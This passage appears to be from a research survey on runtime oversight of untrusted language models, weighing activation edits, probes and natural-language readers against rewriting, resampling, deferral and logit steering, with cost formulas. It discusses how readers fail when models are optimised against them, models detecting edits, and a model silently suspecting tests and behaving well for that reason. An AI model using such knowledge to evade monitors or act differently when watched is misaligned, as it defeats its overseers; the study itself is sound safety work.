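Describing several activations at once saves time, because a server can batch the descriptions, but it doesn't reduce computation much. A probe that selects which activations to describe would save more computation. So would a reader that answers questions, since a "yes" or "no" takes only one or two tokens. A runtime overseer might therefore ask a few fixed questions while the model is working and reserve full descriptions for cases where the model has already paused.

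Turning a finished description into an edit takes comparatively little time and compute, because the reconstructor generates no text and can process the original and edited descriptions together in one pass through part of a model.

### Who can make the edit

All of these methods require control over the computer that runs the model. Customers of a closed model only exchange text with the developer's servers, so they can check or reject an answer but can't access the activations that produced it. They have to rely on the developer to run the overseer. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can install an editor itself, although ordinary vLLM needs a plug-in to let users change activations.

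Outsiders don't necessarily need a copy of the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* describes a service that hosts open-weight models and runs experiments on their internals for remote users. The developer of a closed model could offer something similar to an outside auditor or a customer with its own trusted model. For runtime use, the trusted model would have to be close to the untrusted model's server, because any network delay increases the number of tokens generated before the trusted model's verdict arrives.

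A developer would have good reasons to limit customers' access to activations. Activations can reveal information about a model that its owner wants to protect, and a customer who can add a refusal vector can also subtract it. A safer interface might let customers choose from tested edits whose direction and maximum strength the developer has fixed.

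## Whether readings and edits hold for an uncooperative model

Even a fast, well-placed editor works only if its readings track what the untrusted model is doing, its edits act on a cause of that behaviour, and later computation doesn't undo the edits. Researchers have tested these conditions almost entirely on ordinary models, or on models instructed or trained to misbehave. None of these models were trained to work against a reader or an editor, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to be safe, but one that works on them could still fail on an uncooperative model.

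One problem with readings is that researchers often label the examples for a lie detector by whether the instructions told the model to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied probes of this kind to a model's own answers in a game, and the probes didn't consistently rank lies above truthful answers. Such probes have even less signal to use when a model deceives without instructions.

A direction can predict a behaviour without causing it, and a successful edit shows only that the model used the direction during the test. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a small model through its training. Each prompt paired several names with tasks and then asked for one name's task. When a probe disagreed with the model's answer, the system pushed the activation towards the probe's answer. Early in training, this lowered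 accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 percent. By the end, it raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 percent, perhaps partly because the probe had become better at choosing the answer.

An uncooperative model might also pursue a goal in more than one way, so an edit that blocks one way may leave the others available. Tests on habits, such as asking needless questions, can't reveal this, because stopping the habit solves the whole problem.

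### False statements in written descriptions

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false details. For example, one description of Opus 4.6's activations on a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against the original texts and found that about 64 percent of claims about themes were right, compared with 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for finer details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind probably won't fix this.

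The researchers therefore trust themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

They could test these rules only on claims about the input text. Recurrence may be weaker evidence that a claim is true when the claim is about plans or motives, because a reader with a consistent bias could repeat the same false claim at every token.

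Another experiment tested how much the descriptions depend on the summaries that Claude writes for the start of training. Researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that for one they asked Claude to write false statements related to the text instead of summaries. After full training, reconstructions from the reader that started with false statements explained 68 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 70 percent for the normal reader. But 99.3 percent of the statements from the reader that started with false ones were implausible when judged against the text. Even for the normal reader, only 7.6 percent of statements were plausible at the end, down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning.

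A few true details may have been enough for the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when it was supposed to write only falsehoods. An autoencoder trained on just the part of the summary about the end of the text explained 67 percent of the variance. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use.

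Training did remove statements that were useless for reconstruction. When the researchers ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. Training would not remove a false statement for this reason if the statement helped the reconstructor.

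The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Statements from Anthropic's reader for Opus 4.6 are far more accurate, although its reconstructions are worse, explaining 61 percent of the variance. So a developer can't use the reconstruction score to judge whether descriptions are true. An overseer making edits could also rewrite a false sentence, get a vector that changes the model's behaviour, and misunderstand why the edit worked.

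Readers that answer questions have similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift these readers' scores by about 10 percent, and that false answers were harder to spot because a plausible answer can be guessed from the question.

### Whether later computation undoes an edit

Models can partly compensate when some of their components are disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such repair in many later layers of different models, but it was imperfect and noisy.

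Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is opposition that was there all along. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons and measured the contribution of each later component $r$, which roughly followed a straight line:

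$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when it is removed and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose the main neuron contributes 10 to the correct verdict, and a later component has $\mathrm{own}_r$ = 0 and $\gamma_r$ = −3. The normal total is 10 − 3 = 7. Removing the signal also removes the later component's opposition to it, so the total falls to 0 rather than −3. The later component's change from −3 to 0 looks like partial repair of the damage, but it happens only because there is no signal left to oppose.

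Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The researchers had picked components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. If this account is right, such opposition weakens an edit by a fairly predictable amount, and a developer who sets the edit's strength by its effect on the output has already allowed for it.

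It would be more serious if the model cancelled the added vector itself. Shih and colleagues added steering vectors at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the intended effect unless it came late in the network. The layers in between had not quickly turned the vector into some other lasting change, so the edit depended on the vector surviving through many layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that later layers of Llama 3.1 8B gradually weaken an added vector. An editor should therefore measure how much of the change remains near the end of the network.

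Models can also recover partway through an edited answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant subjects. In one example, when asked how to calculate probabilities, Llama 3.3 70B started describing body positions, then said it had made a mistake and returned to the question. It openly recovered like this in 3.8 percent of its steered answers, and four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. None of the models restarted in this way without steering.

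Much of this seems to come from the model reading its own text, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered model did. An edit towards honesty shouldn't make the text look off-topic, so it may prompt fewer such corrections. The study warns that the same tendency could interfere with beneficial steering, because the model can't tell a helpful edit from a harmful one.

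### How often models notice an edit

A model that notices an edit might behave differently while it is active. To test whether models notice, researchers usually add a vector for an unrelated concept, such as bread, after telling the model that this might happen. They then ask whether it detects anything. The rates vary widely:

| Study | Models | How often they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, at the best layer and strength |
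| Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness* | Seven open models, without special training | 0–8% |
| | The same models, trained to notice | 43–95.5% |
| Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection* | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with two different prompts | 0.3% and 39.9% |

The figure for Claude counts only cases in which the model also named the concept, which is often harder than noticing it. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), one model that also processes images reported 61 percent of the added concepts but named only 3.3 percent.

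Models sometimes appear to notice edits to their activations when they haven't. Hahami and colleagues found that the vectors made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, and that this fully explained its apparent success at detecting them. But a bias towards "yes" can't explain how the same model could identify, with up to 88 percent accuracy, which of ten sentences had been altered when the change was in an early layer.

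*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that models' ability to notice edits to their activations appears during the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It also found that default tests understate this ability, so low rates in those tests are poor evidence that a model can't notice edits. A runtime editor wouldn't tell the model to expect an edit, though, and models in the study noticed edits less often and gave more false reports when they were asked only whether anything was unusual.

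Noticing an edit did not help models resist it. Rivera and Africa tried to steer five of their trained models towards wrong answers, and succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than with the original models. But the training had also damaged some of the models' general ability, and nobody had given them a reason to resist, so this is weak evidence about how an uncooperative model would behave. Developers should assume that a model may be able to tell when an edit is active, and test its behaviour both with and without edits.

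### Keeping readers out of training

A reader can become unreliable if a model is optimised against it. The simplest precaution is to train the model without using the readers that will guard it once it is deployed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant test. It used internal signals to successfully train models not to cheat at a number puzzle or give harmful answers, then checked whether a probe built on the original model could still recognise these behaviours. The table gives the probe's balanced accuracy for cheating and its AUROC for harmful answers. Chance is 0.5 for both.

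| Behaviour and model | Before training | After training that lowered an internal score directly | After training that used the score only as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers, Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Harmful answers, Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Direct use in training did much more damage, but for harmful answers the two kinds of training also used different detectors. Both kinds used an internal score, so the comparison only indirectly supports full separation.

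A developer who wants an internal signal in training can take it from a frozen copy of an earlier model run on the same text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) did this so that the model in training couldn't earn rewards by changing the activations that a probe reads. A frozen copy is less useful at runtime, because its activations show how the old model processes the text, not what the current one is computing.

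### Holding readers in reserve

A developer can also build some readers that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions of a model. Even without training against a reader, a developer who keeps discarding the versions it flags will eventually favour one that it misses.

Fel and colleagues come closest to testing this. After training, they tried new probes, including more complex ones and probes at other layers. A new linear probe detected cheating with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98, even where the original had fallen to 0.57. In an image model, a new linear probe scored only 0.59 at the same layer after one treatment meant to erase information about the background. But a more complex probe at that layer still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Reserve readers should therefore differ from the main one in type and layer.

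But the researchers trained these readers afterwards with fresh labels, so the readers were not held in reserve. They also tested the cheating probes on transcripts written by the original model. This shows that the trained model's activations still distinguished cheating from honest work in another model's transcripts, which is easier to establish than whether a reader would catch the trained model's own misconduct.

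### Retraining after each update

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested retraining more directly by measuring probe accuracy as a model underwent reinforcement learning. The accuracy of a probe left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each checkpoint ended at 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss.

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), after reinforcement learning, an unchanged probe still separated problems with a derivable answer from those without one, with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.99, but its threshold no longer worked. A score above 0 was supposed to mean that the answer could be derived, yet in one group of runs, problems without a derivable answer scored between 2 and 13 on average. Resetting the threshold on new data may sometimes be enough, and it requires fewer labels than training a new probe.

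*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting an unchanged direction beside the retrained ones, to help developers see whether the model's activations have changed or only the probe has. Prepared edits also need checking after a model is updated. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that fine-tuning could restore a behaviour that researchers had suppressed by building a steering vector into the weights, even though that weight change remained almost intact. The paper favours runtime steering where possible, because developers can recompute the vector after an update.

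Retraining a probe depends on correct labels. If a developer doesn't notice an uncooperative model's misconduct in the new data, they will label it harmless and train the probe to ignore it.

### Requiring agreement and checking behaviour

Suppose two readers each detect 80 percent of misconduct and flag 1 percent of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to flag a case cuts the false positive rate to 0.01 percent but also cuts the detection rate to 64 percent. Acting when either one flags a case detects 96 percent of misconduct and flags about 2 percent of harmless cases. An overseer could look closer when either reader flags a case, and make a strong edit only when both do.

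In practice, readers share some errors, especially if they have similar origins. Two verbalisers that start from the same summaries, for example, could agree on the same false statement. Readers can also disagree without either being wrong. In Anthropic's test with a concealed motive, an autoencoder near the middle of the model described the motive, while one at a later layer mentioned only specific habits that resulted from it. A strict rule requiring the two to agree would have discarded the correct description of the motive.

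Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared different kinds of readings but didn't test a rule that required them to agree. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method that traces influences between internal features supported this explanation.

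The team tested readings more thoroughly against behaviour and other outside evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team later found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, which would explain the mistake.

The researchers also used descriptions to measure whether Opus suspected that it was being tested. Signs of suspicion were more common during tests than in ordinary use, and generally became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. These differences support using the readings as a relative measure, but don't show how strongly the model suspected a test in any one case.

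The same experiment shows why good behaviour alone can't prove that an alarming reading was false. On 10 of the 16 tests, more than 5 percent of transcripts had descriptions with signs that Opus suspected a test, and on seven of those 10 it never mentioned the suspicion. A model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason.

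## Comparison with rewriting, resampling and deferral

When a detector flags a step, an overseer can edit the untrusted model's activations, rewrite its text, sample another answer from it, or hand the step to another model or a person. These responses fail on different kinds of faults and do different amounts of damage when the alarm is false.

### What each response needs

Rewriting works only when the fault is visible in the text. If an agent is about to send an invoice to the wrong customer, a trusted model can correct the address without knowing why the agent chose it. Other faults are harder to see. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined plans that chain several software tools together and found that many of the wrong ones were well formed but contained a subtle mistake, such as an unsuitable tool or a step that depended on the wrong earlier result. A rewriter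 could fix such a plan only if it understood the task well enough to do the planning itself. And if two models make the same denial and only one is lying, a rewriter can't tell from the text which denial to correct.

Resampling helps only if the model doesn't repeat its mistake, and language models repeat mistakes more than the randomness of sampling suggests. In the same study, Qwen3.5-9B generated many plans for each task and took the most common one. On 25 tasks, a wrong plan was more common than a correct one, and on 24 of them the same wrong plan was the most common again in another run. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models stand in for individual voters, five times each. Claude cast the same vote all five times for more than 99 percent of voters, and for the groups that the models represented worst, five runs had about the same error as one. Agreement between samples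 is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a model may repeat an answer because it reliably makes the same mistake.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much repeated attempts are worth in a vote:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At $\rho$ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. In the study, telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as starting with small cases, didn't lower the correlation.

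All of these mistakes were unintentional. Resampling would more easily correct a model that misbehaves in only a few of its samples than one with a settled goal, which would probably repeat the fault.

Drawing several answers and keeping the one with the best score can also reward answers that exploit flaws in the scoring model, as Sriraman and Block (2026) explain in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The more answers the system draws, the more likely it is that one of them is bad in a way that the detector misses, and the system may then choose that answer. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that compares answers in pairs and provably removes the problem in the setting they analyse.

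Resampling one step at a time takes much less work than resampling whole attempts. If a task has ten steps and each is acceptable 80 percent of the time, a whole attempt is acceptable about 11 percent of the time. Redrawing whole attempts therefore takes about 93 steps on average, while redrawing only the failed steps takes 12.5. But the detector then has to judge unfinished work. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that when such judgements are imperfect, a method that always pursues the highest score can end up with a lower score than one that samples in proportion to the scores.

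Deferral needs a substitute that can do the step. Research on selective prediction, in which a model answers some questions and declines others, describes half of the problem. It measures the share of questions the model answers, called coverage ($\phi$), and the error rate on those answers, called selective risk ($R$). An overseer also has to count what happens to the rest. If the substitute gets a share $E$ of them wrong, the overall error rate is

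$$\phi R + (1 - \phi)E$$

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the 80 percent of science questions it was most confident about. It got 36.9 percent of those wrong when the researchers measured its confidence by the average probability of its words, and 27.1 percent when they measured it by asking the model to verify its own answers. On a test about common misconceptions, the same change lowered the error rate less, from 44.4 to 39.5 percent. If a substitute took the remaining 20 percent of the science questions and got half of them wrong, the overall error rate with self-verification would be 31.7 percent. A good signal for when to defer can therefore reduce errors considerably, but a poor substitute can offset much of the gain.

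A substitute may also fail on the same questions as the original model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a capable substitute nearly always existed. But a majority vote among the models was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

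*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. An earlier version of the untrusted model is therefore probably a poor source of independent answers, even though it is the best starting point for reading the untrusted model's activations. The overlap matters less for sabotage, because there is no reason to expect a substitute model without the bad intention to repeat the sabotage.

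Editing a model's activations requires knowing what in them the model uses to produce a fault. How the fault originated matters less, as the honesty experiments showed. An edit does not require a visible fault or a capable substitute for the stronger model, which still does the task. But if the model lacks the right fact, as in the trivia experiment, an edit cannot elicit it. Herbster and colleagues present steering as a complement to other defences.

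### The expected loss of a response

To compare responses, suppose a share $p$ of steps is harmful, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and the response removes the harm in a share $s$ of the cases it catches. Each harmful step that gets through costs $H$. The detector also flags a share $f$ of harmless steps, and each of these false alarms costs $c$. If the overseer adds delay worth $k$ per step, the expected loss per step is

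$$L = p(1 - ts)H + (1 - p)fc + k$$

In 100,000 steps with $p$ = 0.1 percent, $t$ = 90 percent and $f$ = 1 percent, the detector catches 90 of the 100 harmful steps and flags 999 harmless ones. An edit that works 60 percent of the time fixes 54 of the 90, which leaves 46 harmful steps. Blocking every flagged step leaves the 10 that the detector missed.

The edit lets through 36 more harmful steps than the block, but it does less damage on the 999 false alarms. If both responses add the same delay, the edit has the lower expected loss only when

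$$H < \frac{(1-p)f}{p\,t\,(1-s)}\,(c_{\text{block}} - c_{\text{edit}})$$

With these numbers, the fraction is 999/36, or about 28. If an engineer loses ten minutes to a mistaken block and one minute to a mistaken edit, editing saves nine minutes per false alarm. It is then better than blocking only if a harmful step causes less than about 250 minutes of work. Many bugs can be fixed in that time, but the damage from a leaked password or a deleted database is usually greater.

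A better detector makes the mild edit harder to justify. At a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, only about 50 harmless steps raise an alarm, and the limit on $H$ falls from 28 times what the edit saves per false alarm to about 1.4 times. In the engineer's case, the edit would be the better choice only if a harmful step did less harm than the loss of about 12 minutes. The next table shows how the limit, expressed as the same multiple, depends on the edit's success rate.

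| Edit's success rate | Harmful steps left | Limit on harm, $f$ = 1% | Limit on harm, $f$ = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 46 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 111 | 5.6 |

Rare misconduct has the opposite effect. If only 10 of the 100,000 steps were harmful, almost every alarm would be false, so the limit for the 60 percent edit at a 1 percent false positive rate would rise from 28 to about 278. A developer needs at least a rough estimate of how often the untrusted model misbehaves before choosing between the two.

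For resampling, $s$ depends on how often the fault recurs. Suppose a redrawn step contains the fault with probability $r$, and the system keeps redrawing until the detector raises no alarm. If the detector's errors are independent from draw to draw and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, then

$$s = 1 - \frac{r(1-t)}{1 - rt}$$

At a detection rate of 90 percent, $s$ is 99 percent for a fault that recurs 10 percent of the time, but only 53 percent for one that recurs 90 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than the edit. In the second case $s$ is lower because the system redraws about five times on average, and the detector can miss the fault each time.

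Limiting the number of redraws fixes most of this. If the system redraws once and then blocks, a fault that recurs 90 percent of the time gets through only when it recurs and the detector misses it, which happens 9 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 91 percent, though most of that success comes from blocking.

Changing how the model generates its answers can also lower the recurrence rate. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, the wrong plans that won the vote made up, on average, 68 percent of GPT-4o-mini's candidates under one procedure and 41 percent under a tree-based one. But on Qwen3.5-9B, both procedures selected the same wrong plan on 14 of 15 tasks.

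Under resampling, a false alarm delays the user by only one more attempt if the new draw passes. But the new draw may well fail too if the detector reacted to the topic rather than to anything the model did. For example, if a harmless question about computer security triggered the detector, the second answer will be about the same topic.

The delay term can outweigh these differences because it applies to every step, not only flagged ones. An extra tenth of a second on each of 100,000 steps adds about as much waiting as an extra ten seconds on each of the 999 false alarms.

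### Steering compared with prompting

Most direct tests of steering compare it with prompting. This comparison is useful for an overseer because a trusted model that detects a problem can add an instruction and have the untrusted model redo the step. A prompt is easy to write and needs no access to activations.

The standard test is AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using the 0-to-2 score that the HyperSteer experiments later adopted. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short instruction for each concept to serve as the prompt. Prompting averaged 0.894 and beat every steering method. The best steering method, a learned direction called ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543, and a difference in means averaged 0.239.

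The same study also tested detection, where a linear probe on the activations did slightly better than a language model reading the text, with an average AUROC of 0.940 compared with 0.929. But steering along the probe's direction scored only 0.098. On this benchmark, the best arrangement would be to detect a concept from the activations and correct the model with a prompt.

Some of the gap came from how the researchers chose the edits. Sparse autoencoder features scored particularly low on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled such features using the tags people had put on online forum posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. The features then steered nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but still not as well as prompts.

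Two newer methods did outperform prompting on AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations by running the same answer through the model with and without the prompt and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed vector changes them equally at every token. They therefore trained edits to imitate the prompt's effect, with a strength calculated from each token's activation. The version that edits every layer is A-PSR, which had the largest concept gain in the earlier table of side effects.

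FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector* in May 2026, moves an activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction each time. A small network $v$ takes the current activation, the time $t_k$ and a written description $d$ of the concept, and the system applies

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v(h_k, t_k, d)$$

for $N$ steps, where $T$ sets the overall strength and $t_k = kT/N$. With the usual settings, $T$ = 2 and $N$ = 3, each step adds two thirds of the network's output. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 5) and the network gives (0.9, 0, 0), then (0, 0.9, 0) twice. The activation moves to (2.6, 1, 5), then (2.6, 1.6, 5), and ends at (2.6, 2.2, 5), so its path bends. Using a single step instead of three lowered the score on unseen concepts from 1.015 to 0.837.

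The table gives the AxBench scores at layer 20 for concepts that were in the training data ("seen") and concepts that were not ("unseen"). Most methods need training data for each concept, so they have no score for unseen ones.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
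| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS clearly beat prompting on the smaller model using one strength for all concepts, while most earlier methods tuned the strength for each. On the larger model, its lead on unseen concepts was only 0.022. Jin and colleagues had to pick their own unseen concepts because the benchmark's list isn't public, and they took the prompting score from earlier work. They estimate that the choice of 100 test concepts can shift the average by about 0.04 on the smaller model, so the lead on the larger model could easily be chance. Prompting also improved much more with model size than FLAS did, which suggests that prompting may do better than FLAS on even larger models.

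The scoring doesn't check whether the answers are true. In one example that Jin and colleagues present as a success, a user asks why stars are hard to see from a city, and the target concept is numerical references. The steered answer says that 181,000 artificial lights light up the sky, attributes that figure to a US government agency, and mentions an unexplained $1,200 in damages to the environment. These figures look invented, but they raised the answer's score because they expressed the concept. An edit like this would be worse than no edit for an overseer that wants more honest behaviour.

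FLAS also transferred poorly to other languages. When Yang and colleagues changed the prompts from English to four other languages, it kept 43 percent of its overall gain, the lowest share of the 13 methods they compared, while prompting kept all of its gain. But they trained FLAS on 500 concepts, and Jin and colleagues found that it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 to beat prompting even in English. It might transfer better if trained on the full 16,000. FLAS also makes each token take 1.4 to 1.5 times as long to generate, though Jin and colleagues had not optimised the code for speed.

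The models in AxBench, like those in the tests of side effects, had no reason to resist a prompt. An untrusted model might ignore an instruction to be honest or only appear to follow it, and an edit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in the same way. The honesty experiments come closer to this situation, because steering worked there even when a prompt told the model to deceive. A prompt is still a sensible first response to overeagerness or a misread instruction, which made up most of what Google DeepMind's monitors flagged.

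### Changing the scores of the next words

An overseer can also intervene between the activations and the text by changing the logits, the scores the model uses to pick its next token. Guided decoding methods either do this or use a separate measure of quality to choose among the most likely tokens.

An, Park and colleagues published a simple version in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (January 2026). They built a table of how strongly each token indicates a desired property, such as an elementary reading level, by counting how often the token appears in texts with and without that property. At every step, their method takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 that indicate the property most strongly. This multiplies a boosted token's odds relative to an unboosted one by about 4.5. If "use" and "utilise" were the only candidates and equally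 likely, boosting "use" would raise its probability from 50 to 82 percent.

Llama 3.1 8B matched the requested reading level, out of three, 84.5 percent of the time with this method and 37.1 percent with a prompt. For politeness, the figures were 77.2 and 56.7 percent. When the researchers shuffled the table so that the boosts went to arbitrary tokens, reading-level accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points, so the gain came from the word statistics rather than from disturbing the model.

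These results are weak evidence about how the method compares with good prompting, because An and colleagues used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. With three reading levels, 37.1 percent is close to guessing. They also didn't compare their method with activation steering. The method is as sensitive to the strength of the boost as activation edits are to their strength. Accuracy was 64.7 percent with a boost of 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and fell with larger boosts.

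An overseer can edit logits without knowing anything about the model's layers, and it can see exactly which tokens it made more likely. But logit editing works only on faults that show in the choice of words, as insults usually do. A sabotaged program may differ from a sound one by a single comparison sign, and that sign is common in both kinds of program. Logit editing therefore misses the same subtle misconduct that rewriting misses.

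### Combining the responses

An overseer can choose a different response for each alarm. The theory behind this is old. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow, which worked out when a classifier should decline to answer by weighing the cost of an error against the cost of declining. The same reasoning works with an edit as a third option. If $q$ is the probability that a flagged step is harmful, the expected losses are

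$$\begin{aligned} \text{leave alone:} &\quad qH \\ \text{edit:} &\quad q(1-s)H + (1-q)\,c_{\text{edit}} \\ \text{block:} &\quad (1-q)\,c_{\text{block}} \end{aligned}$$

Suppose $H$ = 1,000, the loss is 1 from a mistaken edit and 20 from a mistaken block, and the edit works 60 percent of the time. Leaving the step alone is best when $q$ is below about 0.17 percent, editing is best between there and about 4.5 percent, and blocking is best above that. At $q$ = 2 percent, the expected loss is 20 from leaving the step alone, about 9 from editing and 19.6 from blocking. This policy resembles the two-threshold cascade, but it edits the uncertain cases instead of sending them to a language model for a verdict.

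The range in which editing is best exists only if

$$c_{\text{edit}} < s \, c_{\text{block}}$$

This condition doesn't depend on the harm $H$. If an edit works 60 percent of the time, the overseer should use it only if a mistaken edit is less than 60 percent as bad as a mistaken block. If an edit works 10 percent of the time, a mistaken edit has to be less than 10 percent as bad.

The example of 100,000 steps can also show what a mixed policy gains. If a stricter threshold picked out 60 of the 90 detected harmful steps and only 50 of the 999 false alarms, the overseer could block those steps and edit the other flagged steps. Alternatively, it could edit every flagged step, check the result and block any step that fails. The table is based on a hypothetical check that catches three quarters of the failed edits and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless steps. The last column uses the costs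 above.

| Policy | Harmful steps left | False alarms edited only | False alarms blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit every flagged step | 46 | 999 | 0 | 46,999 |
| Block every flagged step | 10 | 0 | 999 | 29,980 |
| Edit uncertain cases, block clear ones | 22 | 949 | 50 | 23,949 |
| Edit every flagged step, then check and block | 19 | 949 | 50 | 20,949 |

Both mixed policies beat both simple ones here. Blocking only the clear cases beats editing everything once $H$ exceeds about 2 times what an edit saves per false alarm, and it beats blocking everything until $H$ reaches about 79 times that saving. Editing everything is best below this range, and blocking everything is best above it. The width of the range is reassuring because nobody will know $H$ precisely.

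A developer who can't estimate $H$ could set a limit on harm instead. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for a model that may decline to answer, where the threshold must keep the error rate within a limit while letting the model answer as many questions as possible. If the limit were 25 harmful steps per 100,000, three of the policies in the table would meet it. For the two mixed policies among them, the loss from false alarms would be about a tenth of the loss from blocking everything.

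These calculations assume that a probe's score can be converted into a reliable probability. The failed thresholds in earlier tests give reason to doubt this. The calculations also assume that an edit works equally well on clear and uncertain cases. If a case is uncertain because the probe's direction fits it badly, an edit along a similar direction may fail on it too. Editing and then checking depends less on the probe, provided the check uses other evidence, such as the text or the agent's next action.

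Some experimental evidence supports combining an edit with a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four models on instructions about answer format and measured how often the answers complied. The table compares a prompt alone with the same prompt plus their single-layer edit. A language model graded coherence out of 100.

| Model | Compliance, prompt | Compliance, prompt and edit | Coherence, prompt | Coherence, prompt and edit |
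|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The edit alone did worse than the prompt on three of the four models, so the two seem to help in partly different cases. The largest model gained the least in compliance but lost almost no coherence.

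An edit could also make resampling more useful. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) notes that sampling methods can do no better than the candidates the base model produces. If the overseer resamples a step with an edit applied, the new candidates come from a changed model, so a fault that appears in every unedited sample may disappear. This would need testing because the edit could also make all the candidates slightly worse.

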